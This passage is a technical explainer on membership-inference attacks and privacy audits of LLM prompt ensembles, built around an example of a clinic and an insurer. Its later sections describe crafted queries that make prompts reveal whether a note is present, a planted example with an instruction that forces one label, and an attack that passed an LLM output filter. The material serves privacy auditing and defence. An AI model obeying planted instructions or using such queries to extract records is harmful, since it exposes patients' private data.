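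Carlini and colleagues also developed what has become the standard calibrated attack, the *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes it as widely regarded as the best attack at very low FPRs for an attacker who sees only a model's outputs. It works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many *shadow models* on data similar to the target's. Half of them include the candidate record.
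2. The attacker records each shadow model's probability p for the candidate's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that include the candidate and another to the scores of those that don't.
4. The attacker queries the real model and calculates how much more likely its score is under the first curve than under the second. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the guess is "member".

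A classical theorem in statistics states that no test can find more members at a given FPR than one that uses the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the model to a single score and assumes the score follows a bell curve.

An attacker targeting prompts uses shadow prompts instead of shadow models. Suppose the probability of "urgent" for the 38-year-old's note centres on 0.80 when the note is absent from the prompt and on 0.93 when it is present, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. An answer of 0.93 is then about 18 times as likely with the note present as without it. With an ensemble of 16 prompts, the two centres are 0.800 and 0.808, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.125. An answer of 0.808 is only about 1.09 times as likely with the note present. The attacker learns very little from that one query because the ensemble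 dilutes the note's effect, not because the attack is crude.

The gain from calibration is easy to miss in an average metric such as accuracy. On the image classifier, LiRA's accuracy was 63.8% and the simple loss attack's was 59.4%. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members and the loss attack found none. A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the candidate and tests whether the real model's confidence is unusually high. It can reuse the same shadow models for every candidate, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was at most a fifth lower than that of full LiRA.

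Testers usually pool the LiRA scores of all records and apply one threshold, which creates another averaging problem. Jälkö and colleagues showed that an overall FPR of 1% is then an average of individual rates that can differ widely. One patient might be wrongly flagged far more than 1% of the time and another almost never. Testers can correct this by subtracting each record's mean non-member score and dividing by its standard deviation before pooling. In their tests, the usual method overstated the average TPR as the number of shadow models grew, while the adjusted method came close to the correct value with as few as 64 shadow models.

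### How precise the estimate is

Suppose an attack learns nothing, so that members and non-members have the same distribution of scores. If there are many non-members, the share of them that a random member outscores is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Such a quantity has a variance of 1/12. The AUROC is the average of this share over the n members, so its standard error is about

√(1/(12n)).

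With m non-members, the full formula is √((n + m + 1)/(12nm)). Adding non-members therefore helps only up to a point and can't make up for having very few members.

| Members | Standard error under guessing | AUROC two standard errors above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

One prompt with four examples can easily produce an AUROC of 0.65 by chance. Duan and colleagues averaged over 50 such prompts, which reduces the standard error to about 0.02, so their average AUROC of 0.72 for single prompts on film reviews is clearly not due to chance.

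An AUROC of 0.55 is harder to interpret. For one ensemble of 16 prompts and 64 notes, the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.62, so the result is consistent with chance but also with a considerably larger leak. For an ensemble of 50 prompts and 200 notes, 0.55 is about 2.5 standard errors above guessing and probably reflects real leakage. The effect is close to guessing in both cases, but in the second it would be wrong to say that the attack failed. If the leakage were concentrated in a few notes, 0.55 would correspond to 20 fully exposed patients out of 200.

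The TPR at a low FPR is no more precise. If an attack finds none of 64 members, the true TPR could still be as high as 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. These calculations also treat the members' scores as independent, which they may not be, because notes in the same ensemble share prompts. A tester should therefore build several ensembles from different notes and report how much the results vary.

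If thousands of records are each tested separately, some will look exposed by chance. The study by Knolle and colleagues used 100 models trained with each record and 100 trained without it, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 for one record's AUROC. A few unexposed records could reach 0.65, but chance can't explain the patients at 0.95.

### When the two groups differ anyway

An AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, whatever the reason. If the clinic's prompts contain notes from last winter and the non-members are notes from this summer, an attack can get a high AUROC just by looking for mentions of influenza.

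In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found this kind of flaw in eight published datasets for testing membership inference attacks. For each dataset, they built a "blind" attack that never queries the model, and it beat the best published attack. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
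|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | TPR at FPR 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | TPR at FPR 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at FPR 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Physics and computing papers from adjacent months | TPR at FPR 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The members in WikiMIA are articles about events before 2017 and the non-members are about events after 2023, so their vocabulary distinguishes them. The books in the Gutenberg dataset were matched by publication date, but the two groups still differed because the site had changed the format of its prefaces, and links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions were translated into English, and the two groups were checked to be alike on average. Some members could still be identified because their captions contained characters that the translation software never produced.

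Removing duplicates can also make the groups differ. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document with two copies. The developer deletes one copy if both land in the training data, but keeps both if they land in the test data and the developer checks test documents only against the training data. On some datasets with this problem, a simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of up to 0.86.

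Wang and colleagues avoid systematic differences between member and non-member text by using models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the text used before the save (members) should resemble the text used after it (non-members), and classifiers that saw only the text could not tell the two apart. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters then did no better than guessing, within the margin of error.

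That result does not rule out leakage. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested this with a language model whose developers had published its training data and training order. They repeated the last stage of training, swapping in one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin toss. They then compared the retrained model with the published one, which had not been trained on the inserted documents.

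For new documents that the model had seen once, attacks without a comparison model had AUROCs within 0.07 of 0.5. Comparing each document's likelihood under the model with its likelihood under a comparison model raised the AUROC to 0.77. The leak was the same in both cases because only the attack had changed. At an FPR of 1%, the stronger attack found only 3.8% of members with a single threshold, but 16.5% with a separate threshold for each source of documents.

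The coin toss also mattered because the researchers needed held-back papers to separate the effect of a paper's own inclusion from the model's general improvement on scientific papers. The held-back papers also became more likely under the new model, presumably because it had trained on similar papers. This general gain was almost twice the additional gain from a paper's own inclusion.

Small differences between members and non-members are a particular problem when testing an ensemble because membership has so little effect on the score. In the illustrative model, including a note in one of 16 prompts raises its averaged score by 0.0125. If the members happen to be slightly harder notes, with baseline scores 0.02 lower on average, the uncalibrated AUROC falls from 0.52 to 0.49, which hides the leak.

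Duan and colleagues took their members from the most accurate prompts instead of assigning membership at random. Examples that make good prompts may be clearer than average or otherwise different, and it is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the AUROC. Kulkarni and colleagues avoided this problem in their retrieval experiments by testing each record both in the collection and out of it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that evaluating an attack requires a proper sample of non-members. A clinic can create that sample because it controls its own prompts, but an outside auditor who can only query the finished service may not be able to.

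### What to publish

In *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, Baidoo and Diboo (2026) call for a standard benchmark with several measures. They want researchers to report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or less, compare attacks with simple baselines, and take members and non-members from the same period. They also want separate results for training, fine-tuning and retrieval.

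These recommendations are sensible except for the single score, which combines five signals into a membership score and then averages it over members and non-members together. With equal groups, a perfect attack that gives every member 1 and every non-member 0 averages 0.5, and so does an uninformative attack that gives everyone 0.5. A single number would also hide which patients are exposed.

A useful report on a prompt ensemble would contain:

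- The exact system, including how the developer chose the prompts, what the server returns, how many queries a user may send, and which other private notes the attacker is assumed to know.
- The method for assigning notes to the member and non-member groups, preferably at random, and the AUROC of a blind classifier that sees only the text.
- Results for individual patients, with all of a patient's notes added or removed together. If that is too expensive, results on canaries, with an explanation of why they should be at least as exposed as the most unusual real note.
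- The full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, the TPR at a low FPR, and the AUROC, each with a margin of error and the numbers of members, non-members and separately built ensembles.
- Results for a calibrated attack and for one designed around the way the ensemble combines its answers. The same attacks should also be run on a single prompt, because an attack that finds nothing there can't show that the ensemble helped.
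- The accuracy of the ensemble and of the best single prompt on the same test data, and, as Aerni and colleagues recommend, a comparison with a differentially private method of similar accuracy.

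## Attacks designed against the ensemble

When the insurer submits the 38-year-old's note, the model classifies it like any other note under each of the clinic's 16 prompts. The prompt that contains the note produces only slightly higher confidence than the others, so the average moves by about 0.008. An insurer who knows that the server combines prompts can instead tell the model to answer "urgent" if this exact note is among its examples and "routine" if it is not. Fifteen prompts should then give "urgent" a probability near 0, and one should give it a probability near 1. The average would move by almost 0.0625, the most that any example can move it.

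This query also makes the note's difficulty irrelevant, because whether a prompt contains the note doesn't depend on how hard the note is to label. Differences in difficulty were the main reason the uncalibrated attacker did badly in the illustrative model, so the insurer gets much of the benefit of calibration without running any shadow prompts.

### Planting a canary

Researchers at the University of Southern California built *ContextLeak* around a query of this kind. They use it to audit systems, with an auditor playing the attacker:

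1. The auditor writes a canary and gives it a label that the model rarely chooses by default. Random strings of 64 hexadecimal digits worked best. The researchers also tried strings of rare words and false statements such as "The sun rises in the west".
2. A coin toss decides whether the canary replaces one of the private examples. The prompts have no examples in common, so at most one of them contains the canary.
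3. The auditor sends a query that should make a prompt give the canary's label if it contains the canary, and another label if it doesn't.
4. The auditor looks at the combined result, guesses "present" if the canary's label has more votes than some threshold, and starts again with a new coin toss.

For tasks with free-text answers, the system turns each prompt's answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and averages the embeddings. The auditor then checks whether the average has shifted towards the answer that the canary should produce.

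The standard test used 20 examples, two in each of ten prompts, and usually had 100 runs. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1, all much larger than the models in most earlier tests of prompt ensembles.

In tests on undivided prompts, the researchers used GPT-5 to check every output for leaked examples. This filter stopped all attempts to make the model recite its examples, but the canary attack still succeeded completely because its output was an ordinary label with nothing suspicious in it.

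### From error rates to ε

If a system is differentially private and δ is negligible, an attacker's TPR is at most e^ε times the FPR. The same limit applies to the answer "not present", which is correct in a share 1 − FPR of the runs without the canary and wrong in a share 1 − TPR of the runs with it. Solving both inequalities for ε gives

ε ≥ max{ ln(TPR/FPR), ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) }.

An auditor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has therefore shown that ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The table gives the results of *ContextLeak* for four datasets and three models. The systems add random noise to the votes or the average embedding to achieve a chosen ε. The last row gives the results without noise.

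| ε that the noise should guarantee | ε that the audit measured |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.91 to 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.41 to 1.72 |
| 8 | 1.95 to 2.16 |
| No noise | 2.18 to 2.81 |

The measured values level off partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They fixed the FPR at 10%, so the first term can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. Higher values come from the second term, which gets that high only when the auditor misses very few canaries. The highest value, 2.81, corresponds to a TPR of about 95%.

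The formula also ignores sampling error. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, subtract δ from each numerator and replace every rate with the less favourable end of its confidence interval. This can make a big difference in a small audit. If an auditor detects the canary in 48 of 50 runs with it and raises a false alarm in five of 50 runs without it, the simple formula gives 3.1, but the bound with 95% intervals is only 1.7. The values in the table are therefore better read as estimates than as strict lower bounds.

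### Whether more prompts hide the canary

With one prompt, the audit was tight, meaning it found about as much leakage as the theory allows. With more prompts, it found less leakage, even when the system added no noise. This is the strongest evidence so far that combining prompts protects examples by itself, because the auditor chose both the example and the query to defeat the ensemble.

The protection probably comes from mistakes by the prompts that don't contain the canary. A smaller shift is not enough to explain the result, because without noise, an auditor who sees the vote count only has to tell one vote from none, which is as easy with 64 prompts as with two. As an invented example, suppose a prompt containing the canary reports it 95% of the time, and a prompt without it reports it by mistake 1% of the time. The auditor guesses "present" if at least one prompt reports the canary.

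| Prompts | TPR | FPR | AUROC of the vote count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 16 | 96% | 15% | 0.91 |
| 64 | 97% | 47% | 0.79 |

More prompts produce more false alarms, so the count becomes less informative. But the protection is much weaker than against an ordinary query, where 16 prompts reduced even the calibrated attacker's AUROC to 0.64. It also depends on the model making mistakes when it looks for a text in its prompt, so the same ensemble will protect its examples less if newer models make fewer of these mistakes.

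Other results in the paper also suggest the effect is modest. In one set of tests on chat summaries with no noise, the auditor was right 95.8% of the time. In another, adding more examples to each prompt did not hide the canary, although this weakens some ordinary attacks.

An appendix to *ContextLeak* seems to contradict the paper's main result. The researchers divided 20 examples among different numbers of prompts in the free-text system and found that the audit's accuracy hardly changed, so they concluded that more prompts do not dilute the canary. The two findings may be compatible, because a system with a privacy guarantee scales its noise to the influence of one example. Doubling the number of prompts halves the canary's effect on the average, but it also halves the noise needed for the same ε, so the canary is just as easy to detect. Dilution would then be visible only with little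 or no noise. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The one-prompt result also needs some caution. In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) found a mistake in the privacy analysis of the free-text system that causes the system to add too little noise when there is only one prompt. A one-prompt audit would look tight partly because the system leaks more than it should. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison without noise.

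### Ordinary records as canaries

Ordinary text such as a medical note can leak too, so these audits don't necessarily exaggerate the risk to real patients by using random digits as canaries. Xia and colleagues used ordinary examples as canaries, drawn at random from datasets of news articles, questions, conversations and similar text, and asked the model directly whether the example was present. Their estimates came close to the theoretical limits. A direct question evidently works for any text that the attacker has, including the 38-year-old's note, which the insurer has.

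Xia and colleagues got these estimates by separating the language model from the noise. At temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable token, its answers hardly vary. The researchers therefore ran the prompts 10,000 or 50,000 times without noise and simulated the noise separately, 400,000 times for some systems. They argue that repeating the whole process for every trial, as earlier audits did, takes a lot of computation and gives loose, unstable estimates.

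For free text, they also chose better answers for the auditor to ask for. The embeddings of "Yes" and "No" are only 0.7 apart, out of a maximum of 2, so one changed answer barely moves the average. An automatic search found pairs of sentences more than 1.5 apart.

Xia and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B. *ContextLeak* had little success with the same model, reaching 50% to 53% accuracy at every noise level, and its researchers blamed small models' weaker ability to follow instructions. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of the query or the choice of canary may matter as much as model size. Either way, the low AUROCs in earlier tests with small models don't show that those ensembles would withstand a direct question.

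### What the auditor sees

In *ContextLeak*, the auditor sees intermediate results that a customer would not. For classification, the auditor sees the number of votes for each label, after any noise is added, while the customer gets only the winning label. For free text, the auditor sees the average embedding, while the customer gets the text whose embedding is closest to that average, chosen from texts the model wrote without any private examples.

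In the clinic example, if the insurer asks directly about the 38-year-old's note and every prompt answers correctly, the vote is 15–1 for "routine". Without the note, it would be 16–0. The insurer can therefore tell whether the note was included if it sees the count, but not if it sees only "routine".

Xia and colleagues therefore distinguish a *black-box* attacker, who sees only the final output, from a *white-box* attacker, who also sees intermediate results such as noisy vote counts. Duan and colleagues' voting results concern a server that reveals more than its final output, because it publishes its vote counts.

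### SELENA and the wrong test records

SELENA, a search-based ensemble defence for trained classifiers by Tang and colleagues, shows how much a result can depend on which records the tester attacks. Its final network is trained on the outputs of other networks, using for each image only those that were not trained on it. In the standard version, ten of the 25 networks are not trained on any given training image, and customers can query only the final network.

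The final network learns how the ensemble's models respond to images they were not trained on, so it should respond to members and non-members in the same way. Tang and colleagues reported that SELENA was more accurate and harder to attack than adversarial regularisation, an earlier defence that trains a model against a simulated attacker. SELENA also needs no public data, unlike earlier defences in which one network learns from another.

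Aerni and colleagues attacked the final network with LiRA, the standard calibrated attack, and changed the images they tested.

| Images tested | Members found at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 6.8% |
| Mislabelled images | 13.8% |
| Mislabelled images, half of them with a correctly labelled copy in the training data | 52.7% |
| Mislabelled images, all with a mislabelled copy in the training data | 99.7% |

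Without any defence, the attack found 13.4% of ordinary members, so SELENA halved the leakage for typical images but offered little protection for the most exposed ones.

The copies matter because the final network can learn a picture's wrong label through them. Suppose the training data contain a picture of a bird mislabelled "airplane" and a nearly identical picture with the correct label. For the correctly labelled picture, SELENA uses the answers of networks trained without it, but some of these networks were trained on the mislabelled one and are likely to answer "airplane". The final network learns this mistake and so leaks the mislabelled picture's membership.

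Aerni and colleagues attacked the ensemble directly and did no better than guessing when they submitted the target image. The attack worked when they submitted the image's nearest neighbour instead. The original proof still holds, because it covers only queries with the exact image.

Aerni and colleagues found several such pairs in the CIFAR-10 photographs, including a bird that closely resembles a picture labelled "airplane", although Tang and colleagues had thought such pairs were unlikely in practice. The last row of the table is less realistic, because Aerni and colleagues found no pairs in which both pictures were mislabelled. They compare that test to an attacker planting data. The 52.7% is close to the most the attack could achieve in its test, since the copy was present only half the time.

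A clinic could have the same problem if it used its ensemble to label new notes and then put the labeled notes in a single prompt for customers. A new note that resembled the 38-year-old's could receive the same unusual label.

### Control over the queries

Chadha and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from choosing the queries. They audited several systems that add noise to an ensemble's votes and return only the winning label. One was PATE, which trains a separate network on each part of the data. Another was PromptPATE, Duan and colleagues' later version of PATE for prompts. The audited PromptPATE ensemble had 200 prompts with one example each and ran on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

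They compared three attackers:

- One tests for an ordinary record and submits the same query over and over.
- One does the same with a deliberately mislabelled record.
- One plants a harmful record but can learn about it only from ordinary queries.

Against PromptPATE, both attackers who repeated a query achieved nearly the maximum leakage that the noise allowed. A prompt with only one example is easy to influence, because if it would otherwise misclassify a record, adding that record with its correct label can reliably change the prompt's vote. PATE leaked the least of the ensembles because it divides its data at random, which makes it harder for the attacker to predict whether a record will change a network's vote. These figures are for the most revealing queries, so an attacker who picked queries carelessly would learn less.

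All the systems leaked much less when the attacker had to use ordinary queries, and PATE's leakage was negligible. On most ordinary queries, nearly all the prompts or networks agree, so one vote has little effect on the winner. It is also hard to write one training record that changes a network's vote on many different queries.

With PromptPATE it was still significant, because a prompt example can contain instructions. One of the planted records contained an instruction to give the same label whatever text followed, so it could change its prompt's vote on every query. A clinic that copies text from referral letters or online forms into its prompts should therefore check that text for instructions, even if all its customers are honest.

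### Recovering vote counts from labels

Returning only the winning label does not always hide the vote count. Suppose the clinic adds random noise to each label's total before choosing the winner, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that "urgent" wins is then

Φ((votes for "urgent" − votes for "routine") ÷ (σ√2)).

With σ = 4 and a vote of 11–5, "urgent" wins 86% of the time. If the 38-year-old's note changes one vote from "routine" to "urgent", "urgent" wins 92% of the time. An insurer that submits the same query about 1,000 times can usually distinguish these two cases by the share of "urgent" answers.

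Wang, Schuster and colleagues (*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, 2022) carried out this kind of attack on PATE. The votes came from 250 networks labelling images of digits, with ten possible labels. The attacker counted how often each label won and searched for the vote totals that would best explain those frequencies. The attacker assigned an average of 11% of the votes to the wrong label on one dataset and 5% on the other, while staying within the number of queries that PATE's privacy limits allowed.

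A 5% error is about 12 votes out of 250, but one training example normally changes only one vote, so the recovered totals were far too rough to reveal membership. Wang and colleagues stress that their attack did not break the differential privacy guarantee. The totals do reveal information about the person in the query. In a separate experiment, 250 models predicted people's incomes from data that left out education. Their predictions differed more often for people with PhDs, so an attacker who saw the votes could identify these people with 75% precision when half of the test group had PhDs.

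More noise often made the vote totals easier to recover. Without noise, repeating a query always returns the same label, so the attacker learns nothing new after the first answer. When one label still wins nearly every time, repeated queries reveal little about the other labels. More noise lets those labels win sometimes, which reveals more about their totals.

A prompt ensemble that only votes and returns a label is therefore safe from this attack as long as its answers never vary. But many language-model services choose tokens partly at random, which can have the same effect as noise. If the clinic's prompts sometimes change their votes between identical queries, the insurer can again learn something about the vote totals by repeating a query.

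The server could store its answers and return the same one whenever a query is repeated. Chadha and colleagues mention this defence, as do Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make tiny changes to a query so that it no longer matches the stored one. Storing answers is also impossible if the system keeps queries secret from the server.

### Which access matters most

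The table compares what the insurer could learn by asking the clinic's 16 prompts directly about the note, assuming that each prompt answers correctly.

| What the server returns | Effect of the note on the answer | Does limiting queries help? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote counts | 15–1 instead of 16–0 | Very little, because one query can be enough |
| Average probabilities | A shift of up to 0.0625 | Very little, for the same reason |
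| Winning label, no randomness | None | Yes, because the insurer has to search for a query that nearly splits the vote |
| Winning label, noisy votes | A small change in how often each label wins | Yes, because the insurer needs many repetitions |

Whether the ensemble reveals vote counts and probabilities matters most. *ContextLeak* sent only one query per run, so a limit on queries would not have stopped it. Rounding the probabilities helps less against these attacks than against an ordinary query, because the attacks shift the probabilities much more. With 16 prompts, one prompt's share of the vote is 0.0625, which rounds to 0.1, so the shift is visible even at one decimal place.

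A server can also limit the queries that users may write. Accepting only clinical notes in a fixed format makes direct questions harder to ask, though a model may still follow an instruction hidden in a note. Automatic screening is not a reliable substitute. Xia and colleagues tested a defence that uses a second language model to detect queries that might leak private data, and it could not reliably tell attacks from harmless queries.

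Returning only a label would be the clinic's most effective restriction, but it is not a complete defence. HAMP, another defence that Aerni and colleagues tested, scrambles a classifier's probabilities while keeping the order of the labels. Against HAMP, LiRA found 2.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Another attack used only the labels, checking whether the classifier correctly labelled 18 altered versions of each image, and found almost three times as many. Among mislabelled canaries, it found 28.5% of members.

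HAMP protects a single network, and attacks of this kind should be harder against an ensemble. The Brainwash attack, for example, relies on the fact that it takes more mislabelled copies of a note to change a prompt's answer if the prompt contains that note. With 16 prompts, the winning label changes once about half of them have switched, and the prompt containing the note can delay this only until the next prompt switches. The insurer would have to detect that small delay without knowing when the label would have changed if the note were absent. None of these studies tested such an attack on a noise-free prompt ensemble that returns only labels.

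## Why dilution alone is not differential privacy

A prompt ensemble that returns only the winning label, and always the same label for the same query, gives an attacker very little information. But it has no useful differential privacy guarantee, no matter how many prompts it combines.

### A vote that one note can flip

Suppose the clinic runs 49 prompts, so that two labels can't tie, and another practice submits a borderline note. The vote is 25 to 24 for "urgent". One of the 25 prompts contains the 38-year-old's note, and with another note in its place it would have voted "routine". Call the clinic's notes D, and call the same notes with that one replacement D′. The server makes no random choices, so

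Pr[M(D) = "urgent"] = 1 and Pr[M(D′) = "urgent"] = 0.

The definition of differential privacy then requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

Because e^ε multiplies zero, δ has to be 1 whatever the value of ε. Every system satisfies the definition with δ = 1, even one that publishes all its notes.

Votes this close may be rare, but differential privacy must hold for every possible set of notes, and an attacker who chooses the queries needs only one near-tie. Refusing to answer when the vote is close doesn't help. If the server answers only when the lead is at least five votes, it answers at 27–22 and refuses at 26–23, so a single note can determine whether it answers.

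A server that makes no random choices can be differentially private with δ below 1 only if it ignores its notes. If it satisfies the definition, the argument above shows that replacing one note never changes an answer. Replacing notes one at a time can turn any set of notes into any other set of the same size, so the server must give the same answers whatever notes it holds.

Averages fail for the same reason. One example can move an average over K prompts by at most 1/K, but differential privacy compares the probabilities of outputs, not how close the outputs are. Someone who knows the other prompts can tell 0.808 from 0.800, and could detect a difference of 0.000001 if the server returned enough decimal places. Rounding does not fix this, because a small change can still cross a rounding boundary, since 0.849 rounds to 0.8 and 0.851 rounds to 0.9.

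An average can reveal every record in it, even to someone who doesn't already know the others. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) describes a pool of records in which every possible selection has a different average. For example, if two of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 are picked, the six possible averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4.5, 5 and 6, so an average of 5 reveals that the numbers were 2 and 8. With a larger pool of this kind, the average reveals more information.

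Low sensitivity is therefore not enough to prove differential privacy. The server also needs randomness, in an amount matched to the sensitivity, so that the same outputs are possible with and without the note, at similar probabilities.

### Sampling one token

Language models often choose their tokens at random anyway, so a prompt ensemble may already have some of the randomness it needs. Suppose the server averages the K probability distributions and draws the next token from the average. Write y_k(S) for the total probability that prompt k gives to a set of tokens S. Then

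Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = (1/K) · (y_1(S) + y_2(S) + … + y_K(S)).

The server would get exactly the same distribution by picking one of the K prompts at random and drawing a token from that prompt alone. Replacing one note changes only one term in the sum, and that term can't change by more than 1. Therefore

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + 1/K.

This is (0, 1/K)-differential privacy. With 16 prompts, δ is 0.0625.

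The result requires that the prompts are fixed and share no examples. If a note is in r prompts, δ becomes r/K. The server must also sample from the unmodified average. It may make each prompt's distribution more or less random before averaging, but if it always picks the most probable token of the average, one note can again change which token it picks.

At first sight the guarantee looks strong. It implies that TPR ≤ FPR + 1/K, and the area under that limit is

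AUROC ≤ 0.5 + δ − δ²/2.

For one token from 16 prompts, no attack can have an AUROC above 0.56, even if the attacker knows all the other notes.

But a much worse system satisfies the same guarantee. It picks one of the 16 prompts at random and publishes all four notes in it. Each patient's note has a 1/16 chance of appearing in full, which δ = 1/16 allows. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) makes the same comparison for image generators and similar models. It proves that, under some assumptions, n generated samples from a model trained on m records satisfy a guarantee with δ on the order of n/m, and points out that publishing n of the m records at random would give about the same guarantee.

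Labelling more notes doesn't solve this. With n notes, the clinic can have at most n non-overlapping prompts, so 1/K is never below 1/n. A meaningful guarantee needs a δ far below 1/n.

The δ terms also add up over tokens. After T tokens, their sum is T/K, so the guarantee for 16 prompts is empty after 16 tokens. A slightly better calculation uses the chance that the server picks the prompt with the 38-year-old's note at least once:

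δ = 1 − (1 − 1/K)^T.

δ reaches 0.48 after 10 tokens and 0.998 after 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The clinic would need about 100,000 prompts to keep δ near 0.001 for a 100-token answer.

The server could instead pick one prompt for the whole answer, which keeps δ at 1/K however long the answer is. This improves the formal guarantee but probably increases the actual risk, because the other prompts no longer dilute the chosen one. If the chosen prompt contains the note, the model may copy the note into its answer.

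Accepting a positive ε doesn't easily reduce δ. Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so the ratio between a token's probabilities with and without the note is finite, but it can be very large. Suppose the note names a rare drug. With a suitable query, its prompt gives that name a probability near 1, and the other 15 prompts each give it a probability of one in a million. The note then raises the averaged probability from 0.000001 to about 0.0625, a factor of roughly 62,500, which corresponds to an ε of 11. No one can say in advance how large this factor could be for every possible note and query.

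### From ε to AUROC, but not back

If a system does satisfy differential privacy with a known ε, there is a limit on the AUROC of any attack. Suppose δ is zero. The definition then gives the same two limits that auditors use to estimate ε:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR).

On the ROC plot, the first is a steep line up from the bottom left corner and the second is a shallow line into the top right corner. They meet where the FPR is f = 1/(1 + e^ε) and the TPR is 1 − f.

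The area under the two lines consists of a triangle of area f(1 − f)/2 and a trapezium of area (1 − f)(2 − f)/2. Together they come to exactly 1 − f, so

AUROC ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 99.97% |

The expression e^ε/(1 + e^ε) is also the highest possible accuracy when members and non-members are equally common, a standard result that Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) restate in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. *That which we call private* (2019) uses only the first of the two limits and concludes that at ε = 1 the TPR can exceed the FPR by up to 63 percentage points. Using both limits lowers that maximum to 46 points.

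*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives a version of this bound for an attacker who doesn't start from even odds. If the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that the 38-year-old's note is in the prompts, then at ε = 1 nothing the server returns can raise that above 2.7%. This ε has to cover everything the insurer sees, including the answers to all its queries.

The limit on AUROC assumes that members and non-members come from the same distribution. Differential privacy compares outputs with and without the same note in the prompts, whereas a typical test compares one group of notes with another. If the two groups differ anyway, an attack can exceed the limit even against a server that returns nothing, for which ε is 0. A small test can also exceed the limit by chance.

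The formula can't turn a measured AUROC into a privacy guarantee. If a developer measures an AUROC of 0.52 and solves for ε, the result is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. This is only a lower bound on ε, and there may be no finite ε.

Lowy and colleagues prove that this can happen. They consider an attacker who knows a pool of 2n records, a random half of which went into the private data. For n = 6, they give an algorithm that keeps this attacker's accuracy at or below 52%, and the same reasoning as above limits the AUROC to 0.52. Yet the algorithm isn't differentially private for any finite ε, because for some data sets, an attacker who knows the other five records can sometimes be certain about the sixth.

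They also use this definition, *practical membership privacy*, to explain why systems with a large ε often resist real attacks. In one of their examples, a mechanism has ε = 7.5, which guarantees almost nothing on its own, yet an attacker who knows only the pool can reach an accuracy of at most 52.5%. This limit holds only for certain pools.

### Guarantees that draw on other randomness

Differential privacy relies only on the system's random choices. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) describes a continuum from an attacker who knows all the other records, as in differential privacy, to one who knows only how likely each record is to be in the dataset. Three kinds of guarantee assume the attacker lacks some information and use that uncertainty in the proof.

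| Guarantee | Where the randomness comes from | What the attacker must not know | Effect of repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The system's random choices | Those random choices | ε and δ add up |
| Noiseless privacy | The private data | Too many of the other records | Two queries can be enough to break it |
| Privacy of bagging | Which records the system drew from a larger pool | Which records it drew | None, if the draw stays the same |
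| PAC privacy | Which part of a pool is in use, usually with added noise | Which part it is | Limits on the information revealed add up |

#### Noiseless privacy

Bhaskar and colleagues keep the form of the differential privacy inequality but take the probability over the data. Let T be a random database, t_i one of its records, and Aux whatever the attacker already knows. An exact query f is ε-noiseless private if, for any two values a and a′ of the record and any set of outputs S,

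Pr[f(T) ∈ S | t_i = a, Aux] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(T) ∈ S | t_i = a′, Aux].

The majority vote can satisfy this definition, depending on what the attacker knows. Suppose the records are the votes of the 49 prompts, each vote is an independent fair coin toss, and the attacker knows none of them. One vote decides the result only if the other 48 split evenly, which happens with probability 0.115. The inequality then holds with ε = ln(1.115/0.885), or 0.23. If the attacker knows 24 of the other votes and they split 12–12, ε rises to 0.33. If the attacker knows all 48 and they split evenly, no finite ε satisfies the inequality.

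Unlike coin flips, the votes of real prompts often agree because the prompts use the same model. An attacker can also look for queries on which the votes are easy to predict.

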